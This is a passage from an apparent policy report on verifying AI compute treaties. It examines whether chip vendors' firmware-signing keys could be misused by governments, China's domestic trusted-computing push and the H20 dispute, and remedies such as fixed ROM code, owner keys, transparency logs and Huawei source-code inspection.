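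Infiltration can extend to owning the vendor. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. For decades the company sold deliberately weakened machines to governments around the world, and most of its employees did not know. Its customers had chosen a supplier in a neutral country, as a treaty party might do to avoid American and Chinese vendors.

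Governments can also steal signing keys. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian centrifuges, included Windows drivers with valid signatures made with keys stolen from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese chip companies. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The stolen keys were not used to sign chip firmware, but Stuxnet is the closest known example of a state operation using a chip company's signature for sabotage.

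The legal obstacles therefore seem stronger than the practical ones. In the United States, the public record does not establish that the government can lawfully force a chip vendor to sign hostile firmware. The third premise is still plausible because it also covers informal pressure and theft, both of which have good precedents. The vendor's own attitude does little to reassure B. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), from Chinese state media, quotes Jensen Huang telling senators on 3 December that "the U.S. government sets policy". He was talking about export rules, and it would be unfair to treat the remark as a promise to sign anything. But companies ordinarily take this position towards their own governments, and B worries about that relationship.

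### What the lack of a public case proves

Nobody has published evidence that a government forced a chip vendor to sign hostile firmware. How much this should reassure B depends on how likely the public would be to find out. Let *h* be the probability, before considering the silence, that it has happened at least once, and *q* the probability that a case would have become public. The probability that it has happened, given that nobody has heard of one, is:

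*h*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *hq*)

If *h* is 30 per cent, the silence reduces the probability to about 8 per cent when *q* is 80 per cent, but only to about 26 per cent when *q* is 20 per cent. Crypto AG's ownership stayed secret for about 50 years, despite earlier suspicions, and a signed update for a single data centre would leave far fewer copies to examine. Both points suggest that *q* is low and that the silence is weak evidence.

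The absence of a publicly known case is stronger evidence against a common practice than against a rare one. If governments regularly made chip vendors sign hostile updates, many more engineers and lawyers would know, and at least one case would probably have leaked. B is more concerned about the rare case, in which A waits until the treaty matters enough to justify the risk, and A could do that even if it had never tried before.

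## China's demand for domestic control of trusted computing

China is roughly in the position of state B. Much of its computing runs on processors and GPUs whose makers answer to the US government, and Chinese officials and engineers were calling this dangerous long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. In effect, they argue that a state controls a computer only if it holds the root keys. Holding a device's signing key is safer than inspecting the device if the key holder can change it after any inspection.

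The usual Chinese phrase for domestic control is *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". In an April 2016 speech on cybersecurity, Xi Jinping called dependence on other countries' core technology China's greatest hidden danger. He compared an internet company that relies on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundations. A Beijing industry alliance applied the idea to confidential computing in a 2024 standard, *自主可控网络安全技术机密计算安全服务接口规范*. According to its introduction, independent and controllable technology can reduce the risk of backdoors and uncontrollable supply chains at the root.

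This thinking affected government purchases early on. In May 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the central government's procurement centre barred Windows 8 from the computers it bought. The notice gave no reason, according to *剖析中央禁裝Windows 8*, an analysis by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK. Chinese state television later told viewers that whoever controls an operating system can control all the data on the computers that use it, according to the Asian Century Institute's *China's new enemy* (2014).

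Some German officials had a similar worry. ITPro's *Windows 8 could be NSA Trojan, German government warns* describes economics-ministry documents in which officials feared that the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) would let Microsoft control the machine and take choices away from its owner. Germany's information-security office denied having warned the public against Windows 8, but agreed that using it with a TPM 2.0 meant some loss of control.

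### A Chinese module with Chinese algorithms

The TPM follows a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, whose founders include Intel, Microsoft and IBM. China's alternative is the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which does much the same job with Chinese algorithms. The National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing* (2020), the official standard for the TCM's interface, took effect in July 2021 and replaced a 2012 version.

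Ye writes in *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* that China banned foreign TPM chips as early as 1999. The Trusted Computing Group's predecessor had not yet published a TPM specification, so the ban presumably came from that year's general rules on commercial cryptography, which prohibited the sale and use of foreign encryption products. A law that took effect in 2020 replaced this approach with testing and licensing for sensitive products. But when Microsoft required TPM 2.0 for Windows 11 in 2021, many Chinese users could not upgrade because their computers lacked the chip.

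The TCM uses three national algorithms:

- **SM2** creates and checks digital signatures. It can also help two devices agree on an encryption key.
- **SM3** is a hash function.
- **SM4** encrypts data.

IETF's *SM Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* (2021) explains how to use all three to protect an internet connection. In a firmware check, SM3 would hash the file and SM2 would check the signature.

National algorithms protect against a hidden weakness in a foreign one. That concern is reasonable, given the report that the NSA paid the company RSA to promote a suspect random-number generator. But changing the algorithm does not change who holds the secret key. If NVIDIA signed its GPU firmware with China's SM2 algorithm, it could still approve any file it liked. A Chinese ministry could also control its own firmware with an American algorithm, provided the device accepted only the ministry's key.

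Chinese debate sometimes treats the two questions as one. ZoTrus' *国产操作系统代码签名保障* (2026), a blog post by the head of a company with a commercial interest in Chinese code signing, reports a complaint from the technical head of a domestic operating-system maker that hardware drivers still generally carried signatures made with RSA, a widely used public algorithm, and that this left his company dependent on others. The post proposes signing each driver twice, once with RSA and once with SM2. That would give China real control only if its computers refused drivers without an SM2 signature and a Chinese authority held the key. The authority would then have a veto, much as the owner has in Caliptra.

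The dispute over algorithms has also narrowed. The programme for a Trusted Computing Group event includes a talk by an employee of the Chinese chip maker Nationz on support for the SM algorithms in the international TPM 2.0 standard. A chip can therefore follow the international standard and still use Chinese cryptography. Who makes the chip, who certifies its keys and how much power it should have over the rest of the computer remain open to dispute.

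### Trusted Computing 3.0 and its separate control module

Chinese engineers want a module with much more power than a TPM. Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is the best-known advocate of a design called Trusted Computing 3.0. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) write in *The Strategy of TC 3.0* that version 1.0 meant reliable machines with backups and version 2.0 meant the TPM. They argue that the TPM cannot actively defend a computer because its designers did not consider security in the architecture of the whole machine. A Chinese design paper, *一种新的可信平台控制模块设计方案*, objects that the TPM is a subordinate device and that the code making the first measurement is in the BIOS, where an attacker might alter it.

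Version 3.0 adds a Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM). This has its own processor, memory, firmware and operating system, according to openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module*, documentation from an open-source operating-system project that Huawei started. The module works as follows:

1. At power-on, the TPCM starts before the main processor and checks the BIOS.
2. As the computer starts, the bootloader measures the kernel and other boot files.
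3. Once the operating system is running, an agent inside it sends code and data to the TPCM, which checks them against its policy. The TPCM can also monitor the computer directly over the hardware bus.
4. The TPCM sends reports to a management centre, which sets the policies and stores the reference values.

An attacker who controls the operating system might make the agent in step 3 send false data. The direct connection could reduce this risk, but an inspector would need to know which checks rely on it.

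A TPCM also looks rather like the Intel component that Chinese critics call a backdoor.

| Feature | Intel's management engine | TPCM |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own processor and operating system | Yes | Yes |
| Starts before the main processor | Yes | Yes |
| Can observe the main system | Yes, though VT-d can restrict its access to memory | Yes, through the bus and the agent |
| Who can sign its firmware | Intel | Probably the Chinese company that makes it |

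A supporter of the TPCM could reply that the last row matters most. China does not object to a powerful second computer inside a server if a company under Chinese authority controls it. This position is consistent, but a foreign inspector would have the same reasons to distrust the TPCM that China has to distrust Intel's engine.

Huawei offers a TPCM built around the baseboard management controller (BMC) for servers with its Kunpeng processors. Huawei, the server maker Inspur and the processor maker Phytium helped draft *基于BMC的TPCM技术规范*, an industry specification for this design. Using the BMC may avoid adding another component, but it ties the root of trust to a kind of controller with a poor security record. The openEuler documentation lists only one supported server model.

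Evidence of wider use comes mostly from the design's supporters. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their industry alliance had more than 180 members and that the national power grid's control system used the technology.

### Approved processors

A domestic control module is less useful if the main processor beside it runs foreign microcode. In December 2023 a Chinese state testing centre published a list of processors and operating systems it considered "safe and reliable", and the government issued purchasing standards that told public bodies to consider this status. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that the list contained 18 processors, including models from Huawei and Phytium, and none from Intel or AMD. It also reported that companies seeking approval had to submit their development documents and code. If so, the state can examine the code before its agencies buy the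 product, and a state buying from a foreign vendor would want the same access.

A "domestic" Chinese chip may still have a partly foreign design or be made abroad. Hygon, a Chinese supplier of server processors, started from a design it licensed from AMD. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei could still hold the signing keys for such chips, but it would have to trust a foreign factory to build the circuits as designed.

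### The complaint against Intel

On 16 October 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China, which is not a regulator, asked the government to review Intel's products. The association was founded in 2016 with government approval and includes large internet companies and security firms, according to TrendForce's *China Cyberspace Security Association Urges Probe into Intel’s Security Flaws* (2024). Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, published the complaint in full.

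The association supported its security charges with public material and presented no new technical discovery:

- **Processor flaws.** It listed Downfall, which can expose passwords and encryption keys, and several later flaws. It said researchers had told Intel about Downfall in 2022 and that Intel kept selling affected processors without fixing them.
- **Unstable processors.** It cited Intel's own admission, in July 2024, that faulty microcode had made some processors request too much voltage and become unstable.
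- **Remote management.** It accused Intel of using server management to monitor users. As evidence it named a BMC vulnerability from 2019 and an Intel server board whose last firmware update, in December 2022, contained web-server software from March 2014.
- **The management engine.** It called the engine a backdoor and cited the 2017 password flaw and the hidden switch connected with an NSA programme.

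Most of these facts are real problems, and the outdated web server is a good example of careless maintenance, but they do not show that Intel was spying. The association's most serious claim was that the NSA could disable the engine on its own machines while everyone else's remained exposed. That might have given the NSA an advantage, but it is not evidence that the NSA used the engine against anyone.

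Beyond security, the association also objected to Intel's American subsidies, its policy on suppliers from Xinjiang and its refusal to supply some Chinese companies. It said Intel earned almost a quarter of its revenue in China and had about 91 per cent of the country's market for x86 servers in 2022. Those figures show how much China depends on Intel, but also how much business Intel's Chinese competitors could gain.

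Intel answered the next day that it obeyed the law wherever it operated and had always put product security and quality first, according to DoNews' *Accused of having product network security risks, Intel Corporation responds* (2024). By the end of July 2025 the government had taken no substantial action on the complaint.

### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the regulator itself, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU that the company had designed to comply with US export rules for China. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and to submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives an English translation of the notice.

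The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and statements by unnamed American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips was already mature. The notice contained no firmware analysis, test of an H20 or description of how a shutdown command would reach the chip.

The tracking claim had some basis, since researchers have used timed signals to measure the approximate location of NVIDIA GPUs. The shutdown claim was much weaker. Researchers had proposed shutdown controls, and NVIDIA's signing power might let it add one, but nobody had shown that the H20 contained one.

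NVIDIA denied the charge the same day, saying its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. This denial and its later statement about kill switches concerned the chips as sold, but the Chinese regulator was partly worried about what American law might require in the future.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial amount for NVIDIA. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after the review began, and Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. The regulator did not publish the technical details of the alleged problems.

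After the summons, China discouraged purchases of NVIDIA chips less openly, without announcing a formal review of the company. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had sent companies notices advising against using the H20. The advice was strongest for government and national-security work.

### Limits on buying foreign chips

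Officials soon moved from advice to a ban that reached beyond government work. In September 2025 the same regulator barred companies including Alibaba and ByteDance from testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026).

In November 2025 Reuters reported, also from unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The Vanguard USA (2026), relaying The Next Web, says the purpose was to support domestic suppliers. The government published neither the order nor any security findings to justify it.

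In January 2026 China limited purchases of the H200, a stronger GPU that the Trump administration had just cleared for export. Companies could buy it only when necessary, such as for university research. A source told Reuters that officials' wording was so severe that it amounted to a ban "for now". Chinese companies had ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, almost three times NVIDIA's stock, so the limits went against what many buyers wanted. Again, officials did not publish evidence of a backdoor.

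Chinese officials' public reactions in November 2026 mostly concerned American measures other than chip tracking. The Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures when Washington began to require licences for renting out large numbers of advanced chips to customers in embargoed countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she was not aware of a reported NVIDIA rule that would limit cloud providers' Chinese business, and called for fair treatment of companies from every country. No official Chinese response to NVIDIA's tracking condition of 30 November, or to the near-final Chip Security Act, appears to be public. The clearest official objection to tracking is still the H20 notice.

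### Security, industrial policy or bargaining?

The security concern is probably sincere, because it is much older than the present trade dispute and because the strongest H20 guidance applied to the work where a backdoor would do the most harm. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security publicly warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices remotely and advised people in sensitive posts to use domestic chips and operating systems.

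But industrial policy explains better than security why Alibaba should not even test a GPU for ordinary commercial use. According to BGR, officials considered making AI developers buy a share of their chips from Chinese suppliers before settling on the H200 limits. An analyst quoted by BGR estimated that about 60 per cent of China's leading AI models depended on NVIDIA hardware. That dependence gives the government an economic reason to intervene even if no NVIDIA chip contains a backdoor.

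The evidence for bargaining as a motive is mainly the timing. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that the H20 summons came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm, and some observers connected the vague H200 limits with President Trump's planned visit to Beijing in April. Unpublished rules are easy to relax in a negotiation. But bargaining cannot explain the standards and domestic chips that Chinese engineers have been developing for well over a decade.

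The motives also reinforce one another. An official who sincerely fears NVIDIA's signing key will want a domestic supplier, and that supplier will readily encourage the fear. The mixture matters to a treaty negotiator because each motive calls for a different remedy. Better proof of what NVIDIA's firmware does might satisfy a security official, but not a ministry that wants Huawei to sell more chips.

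### The American rule on Chinese cars

The US government applies the same reasoning to Chinese products. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule banning certain Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. The ban covers software for communication and automated driving from model year 2027, and communications hardware from model year 2030.

The rule covers suppliers that Beijing or Moscow owns, controls or can direct. The department argued that such companies might have to give their governments access to data or to the vehicles themselves. It acted against what this report calls a latent capability, as China did with the H20, without first having to find a backdoor in a Chinese car.

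The rule is narrower than China's demand for control of the whole computer, because its definition of software excludes firmware that directly controls a hardware device. As in China, though, security motives are hard to separate from industrial ones. A few months earlier, the US had raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent, which protects American manufacturers whether or not the cars pose a security risk.

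### What changes if B uses its own chips

If B replaces the American GPUs in its data centre with domestic ones, and a company in B holds all the signing keys, A's government can no longer order the vendor to sign a hostile update, which is the power B feared most. B still has to worry about stolen keys, ordinary flaws and any remaining foreign parts.

B's switch to domestic chips makes A's job as verifier harder. When B used American chips, it could tamper with them physically or exploit a flaw, but it did not have the vendor's key. With domestic chips, B's government can ask the domestic vendor to sign firmware that reports less computation than the chips perform. Chinese law would support such a request because it imposes a general duty to assist intelligence work.

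| Chips in B's data centre | Who can sign new firmware | Can A's government use the vendor against B? | Can B's government use the vendor to deceive A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's vendor | A's vendor | Possibly | Unlikely without a stolen key or an exploitable flaw |
| From B's vendor | B's vendor | Unlikely | Possibly |

Attestation does not solve this, because B's vendor would now have the role that NVIDIA has for its own GPUs. A's computer could easily check SM2 signatures, since the algorithms are public. But A would need the same defences against B's vendor that B needs against NVIDIA, including its own reference values and a record of the device keys.

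A might even find Chinese chips harder to inspect. Researchers around the world have studied Intel's Management Engine and NVIDIA's GPUs and published their findings. A's inspectors could not count on similar help with Chinese chips, because China's vulnerability rules restrict what researchers may tell foreign organisations about unpublished flaws.

American chip-tracking requirements could speed up China's shift to domestic technology. CSIS argues that Beijing will present even limited tracking as proof that China needs its own technology. If that persuades Chinese buyers, a policy meant to help Washington locate American chips could increase the number of Chinese data centres it cannot monitor.

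Domestic control makes the two states' positions more equal. If each uses its own chips at home, each has to verify devices whose vendor answers to the other government. Neither can dismiss the other's worry as unreasonable, and each has to offer the kind of access it wants for its own inspectors. That may make a reciprocal agreement easier to negotiate, but it doesn't make either side's firmware easier to check.

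The TPCM could be part of such an agreement, since it is a separate processor that monitors the main one, much like the verification chip that two states might install in each server. But its reference values currently come from a management centre that serves the computer's owner. If B ran that centre, A would learn from a clean report only that the server matched what B had approved.

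## Limiting the vendor's power with fixed code, owner keys, public logs and source inspection

Replacing a foreign vendor with a domestic one changes who holds the signing key, but not what the key can do. Other remedies limit the key's power. Chip designers can put the most important code where nobody can replace it, or make the chip require the owner's signature as well as the vendor's. The vendor can also publish every version it signs, or let a foreign government read its source code.

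### Code that nobody can replace

If the code that counts a chip's work and signs the reports is in ROM, the vendor can still sign other firmware but cannot change the code the treaty depends on. This challenges the argument's second premise, that replaceable code decides or reports the verification result. A boot ROM normally finishes running moments after power-on, so code that monitors the chip continuously would probably need its own small processor.

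Inspectors' findings about a ROM stay true after the inspection. In *Part III*, a study of how states could come to trust treaty hardware in AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest extensive tests, including detailed imaging of the chip, on perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the sample would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. With 100 altered chips, the chance would be only about 10 per cent.

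Designers could instead keep the firmware in ordinary memory and use fuses to block updates. This attacks the fourth premise, that altered firmware can reach the device. Revoking the vendor's keys would not be enough, because OpenTitan's ROM, for example, checks the vendor's signature at every start. A chip with no valid keys left would reject the inspected firmware too. The chip would need a different rule, under which firmware *F* starts only if

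Hash(*F*) = *h*

where *h* is the hash of the approved file, burned into the fuses while inspectors watch.

B would have to check other fuses as well. According to the CHIPS Alliance, a single fuse in Caliptra turns off the check that stops older firmware from running. OpenTitan's ROM patches are also stored in fuses, so the ROM is fixed only if nobody can burn another patch.

The main drawback of fixed code is that its flaws are permanent. In April 2018 the researcher Katherine Temkin disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. Anyone with physical access could use it to run unsigned software through the USB port. The chip could hold small ROM corrections in fuses, but the factory had locked those fuses before sale, so neither NVIDIA nor Nintendo could repair consoles already sold. Under a treaty, a flaw like this would help the prover.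 Leaving the fuses unlocked would have allowed a repair, but it would also have given NVIDIA another way to change the chip.

Permanent code also has to remain secure as cryptography advances. A large quantum computer could forge the signatures that most chips check today. OpenTitan's ROM therefore requires a second signature, made with a quantum-resistant algorithm, unless a setting in one-time memory turns this off. The ROM has four slots for each type of vendor key. If a key leaks, the manufacturer can mark it invalid in new chips, but OpenTitan says this does not protect existing chips.

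Fixed code is best for small, simple jobs, and a GPU's whole firmware is too complicated to freeze safely. A reasonable compromise is to freeze only the code that measures the firmware. A verifier with its own reference values could then detect later changes to the firmware. If someone found a flaw in the fixed code, the parties would have to replace the chips or stop relying on them, so they should agree in advance who would pay.

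### Keys that belong to the owner

A draft by OpenTitan lets an owner install its own keys "without assistance (or interference)" from the chip's manufacturer. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes an earlier form of the process:

1. The current owner erases its secrets and signs a command that unlocks the chip.
2. The new owner creates its own keys and sends the public halves to the current owner, who signs them.
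3. At the next start, ROM_EXT, the stage that the vendor signs, checks this signature and stores the new keys. It also creates a new secret for the owner's attestation identity.
4. The chip starts the new owner's code. If the code's signature is valid, the chip disables the old owner's keys and locks itself again.

The manufacturer can also approve a new owner in step 2, but it cannot unlock a chip that the current owner has locked. In the newer draft, the current owner can name the next owner's key when unlocking the chip, which stops anyone else from claiming it during the transfer.

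This counters the first premise, that the vendor's signature is enough, but only for the code that the owner signs. Only the vendor signs ROM_EXT, the code that enforces ownership, so a hostile version could ignore the owner's keys. OpenTitan also allows a product with one permanent owner, whose keys are inside ROM_EXT, but the vendor could replace those keys by signing a new ROM_EXT.

Caliptra protects the owner better because the vendor and the owner both have to sign the same firmware. However, Caliptra rejects firmware that the owner has not signed only if the chip's fuses contain a hash of the owner's public key. According to the CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra normally takes the owner's key from the firmware package itself, so without that hash the vendor could create its own key, put it in the package and sign as the "owner". The attestation report would show that the owner key had changed,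 but by then the firmware would be running. The hash is optional, since under the CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* the start-up code passes it on only if it is not zero.

Adding an owner's key limits the vendor's power only if the chip requires both signatures. If either signature is enough, the vendor keeps all its power and the owner gains the same power.

| Rule | Can the vendor change the firmware alone? | Can the owner change it alone? | Who can block a patch? |
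|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's signature only | Yes | No | The vendor |
| Either signature | Yes | Yes | Neither can alone |
| Both signatures | No | No | Either |

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of someone misusing the vendor's key and an independent 5 per cent chance of someone misusing the owner's. If the chip accepts either signature, the chance of a bad update that year is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or about 7 per cent. If it requires both, the chance is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent.

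The risks are roughly independent in B's data centre, where the vendor answers to A and the owner answers to B. The rule also protects A there, because B cannot sign firmware that falsifies its reports. But in A's data centre the vendor and the owner both answer to A's government, so B gains almost nothing unless it has its own signature, which proposals for joint signing would give it.

Requiring both signatures lets either party delay an urgent patch. If B loses its key, its chips may never accept another update. B also has to examine each file before signing it, or its signature adds little. The remedy works only on chips that support it, and NVIDIA's current GPUs do not appear to. Caliptra's designers intend it for data-centre GPUs among other chips, but its first version dates only from February 2024 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). B would have to confirm that a particular product contains Caliptra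 and that its owner fuse is set.

### A public log of every version

A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which every signed firmware version must appear before devices accept it. Such logs commonly use a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Suppose a vendor has released eight versions, *F*₁ to *F*₈. The log's operator hashes each file and then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, is left:

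- *h*₁ = Hash(*F*₁), and so on up to *h*₈
- *h*₁₂ = Hash(*h*₁, *h*₂), and likewise *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈
- *h*₁₂₃₄ = Hash(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄) and *h*₅₆₇₈ = Hash(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈)
- root = Hash(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈)

A chip that receives version 6 can confirm that it is in the log without the other seven files, using an inclusion proof that consists of *h*₅, *h*₇₈ and *h*₁₂₃₄. The chip hashes the file to get *h*₆, combines that with *h*₅ to get *h*₅₆, then with *h*₇₈ to get *h*₅₆₇₈, and then with *h*₁₂₃₄ to get the root. If the result matches the published root, version 6 is in the log. A proof for eight versions needs three hashes because 2³ = 8, and a proof for a million versions would need only 20. The proof can be sent with the update, so the check also works on an air-gapped machine.

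A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show B a root that includes a secret version while everyone else sees a different root. Independent witnesses make this difficult. Before signing a new root, each witness checks that the new tree still contains everything in the last tree it signed. The chip accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If four of five witnesses must sign, at least three would have to sign both versions of the log, and an honest witness would refuse. A treaty could choose witnesses from both states and from neutral countries.

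A public log exposes a targeted update only if the chip rejects firmware that is not in the log. Otherwise the vendor could sign a file for particular serial numbers and leave it out of the log, and the chip would accept it on the signature alone. If the chip requires an inclusion proof, which shows that the firmware is in the log, the vendor has to publish the special version where anyone can ask why it exists. The code that checks the proof also has to be in a part of the chip that updates cannot replace, or one logged update could remove the check for all later ones.

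A public log undermines the fifth premise, that the other party cannot tell. It also makes the third premise less likely to hold, because a government that wants a secret signature would have to accept a public entry. But the entry shows only that a version exists, not that it is harmless. A patch with a hidden trigger, like the one Koppe and colleagues built into the division instruction, could appear in the log without anyone noticing the trigger. Outsiders can look for a trigger only if the vendor publishes the file as well as its hash. Publishing the file may help attackers, as microcode makers argue. Logging also delays emergency patches, because they have to wait for the witnesses.

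Apple already uses a log for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. *11th June 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes the central rule that Apple's devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says researchers can list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the programs and run them on a Mac. Apple has published source code only for selected components, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

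By June 2026 Apple was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries and says the transparency guarantees cover every component, including firmware. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor could not fake a report alone. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so part of what it described was still planned.

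In Private Cloud Compute, a server could start unlisted software, but Apple's phones would not send it data. In a treaty system, B could similarly reject reports from any of A's chips running unlogged firmware. Chips in B's own data centre, however, must block unlogged firmware themselves, because a hostile update could shut them down before anyone read a report.

Apple promised in its 2024 announcement, in a passage reproduced by ComputerBase, to publish software within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if an update to it becomes available. Outsiders could therefore know a version's hash for up to three months before they can study the file. A treaty could require publication before the firmware runs. The log limits Apple's secrecy, but Apple alone still decides which software its devices trust.

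### How Britain inspected Huawei's code

Reading an update's source code also undermines the fifth premise, if a reproducible build lets B confirm that the compiled file came from that source. Reproducible builds can be difficult even for an honest vendor, because a compiler may add the date, folder names or other incidental details to the file. Two ordinary builds of the same source then have different hashes.

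Britain tried source inspection on a large scale with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010, under an agreement between the company and the government, to evaluate Huawei products used in British telephone and internet networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products to examine.

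From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the British government and Huawei's headquarters had approved the security of the centre's new building, which could hold all of Huawei's source code. In 2018 the centre had 38 staff and completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of whole deployments.

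In the same report, the board said it had seen no material progress on the problems with Huawei's products that it had reported a year earlier, and it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explains that the board could not properly confirm that the source code Huawei had supplied was the code running in its equipment. Huawei could in principle have shown the inspectors a clean version and shipped another. The same hardware could also run different builds in different parts of a network.

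The NCSC wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have a repeatable build, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) could then compile the source it held and compare the result with the installed file. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that Huawei met the NCSC's standard for eight product builds in 2020 and had promised to meet it for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. This progress came ten years after the centre opened, and the board still found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security during 2020.

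The board did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects it described in 2019, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). But an inspector may have trouble recognising a deliberate flaw among many accidental ones. Aarne and Petrie warn that subtle backdoors could survive review even in open-source designs. They suggest that designers from rival states work together and justify each choice to one another, which would make a suspicious choice easier to notice.

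For a treaty, the first lesson is to require reproducible builds before inspection begins. Otherwise, B's engineers could spend years reading source code without knowing whether A's chips run it. The second is to provide enough inspectors. If an AI server has ten kinds of firmware and each changes four times a year, inspectors would have to review 40 versions a year, about as many evaluations as the British centre completed in 2018. The comparison is rough, because chip firmware may be smaller than the software in telephone equipment and inspectors could concentrate on what had changed. A small, open root of trust would be a more manageable place to start. NCC Group (2023), a security company, has already reviewed one, Caliptra, partly to make sure that nobody could silently drop a measurement.

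Decisions made outside the agreement can also disrupt inspection. In 2019 the United States placed Huawei's British company, including the centre, under trade restrictions, which reduced the centre's output. Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company in November 2020 to keep it working. The NCSC also feared that tighter American rules would prevent it from giving enough assurance about some products, and advised network operators to stop buying them. A treaty would need to exempt inspectors and their equipment from export controls.

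Even a cooperative vendor can slow inspectors down. In 2020, six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre had requested from Huawei arrived after the agreed deadline, although the board found that this did not affect the work. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. B would need the right to choose which products it inspects, and a rule that A's chips could not run an update until B had received the update's source code and build tools.

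## Update signing controlled jointly by treaty parties

An owner's signature protects B only in B's own data centre. Joint signing would extend that protection to A's data centre. Each treaty party would hold a key, and the chips in both countries would reject any update that too few parties had signed. The closest precedent is in nuclear arms control, where engineers had to design instruments that would sit in one country, report to another and be acceptable to both.

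### Instruments that neither side trusted

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, worked on instruments for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. Each instrument is placed in one country, the host, and sends data to another, the monitor. The monitor fears that the host will alter the data, and the host fears that the instrument will send more than the treaty allows. The host therefore will not accept messages it cannot read.

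*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a way to satisfy both. In its example, each message has 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros, and the instrument encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host gets a different key that can decrypt messages but not create them, so the host can read every message before passing it on. A message forged by the host has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending in 16 zeros when decrypted.

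A monitor that held the secret key could still forge data showing that the host had broken the treaty. Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* solves this by joining two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. The parties would then all have to collude to forge data without detection, and an outside arbiter can confirm that the data are genuine. The scheme assumes that the instrument measures correctly, so it would not catch a sensor that reported half the true power consumption.

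Another Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key methods for treaties with many members, all of whom can then check the same signature.

### A message hidden in a signature

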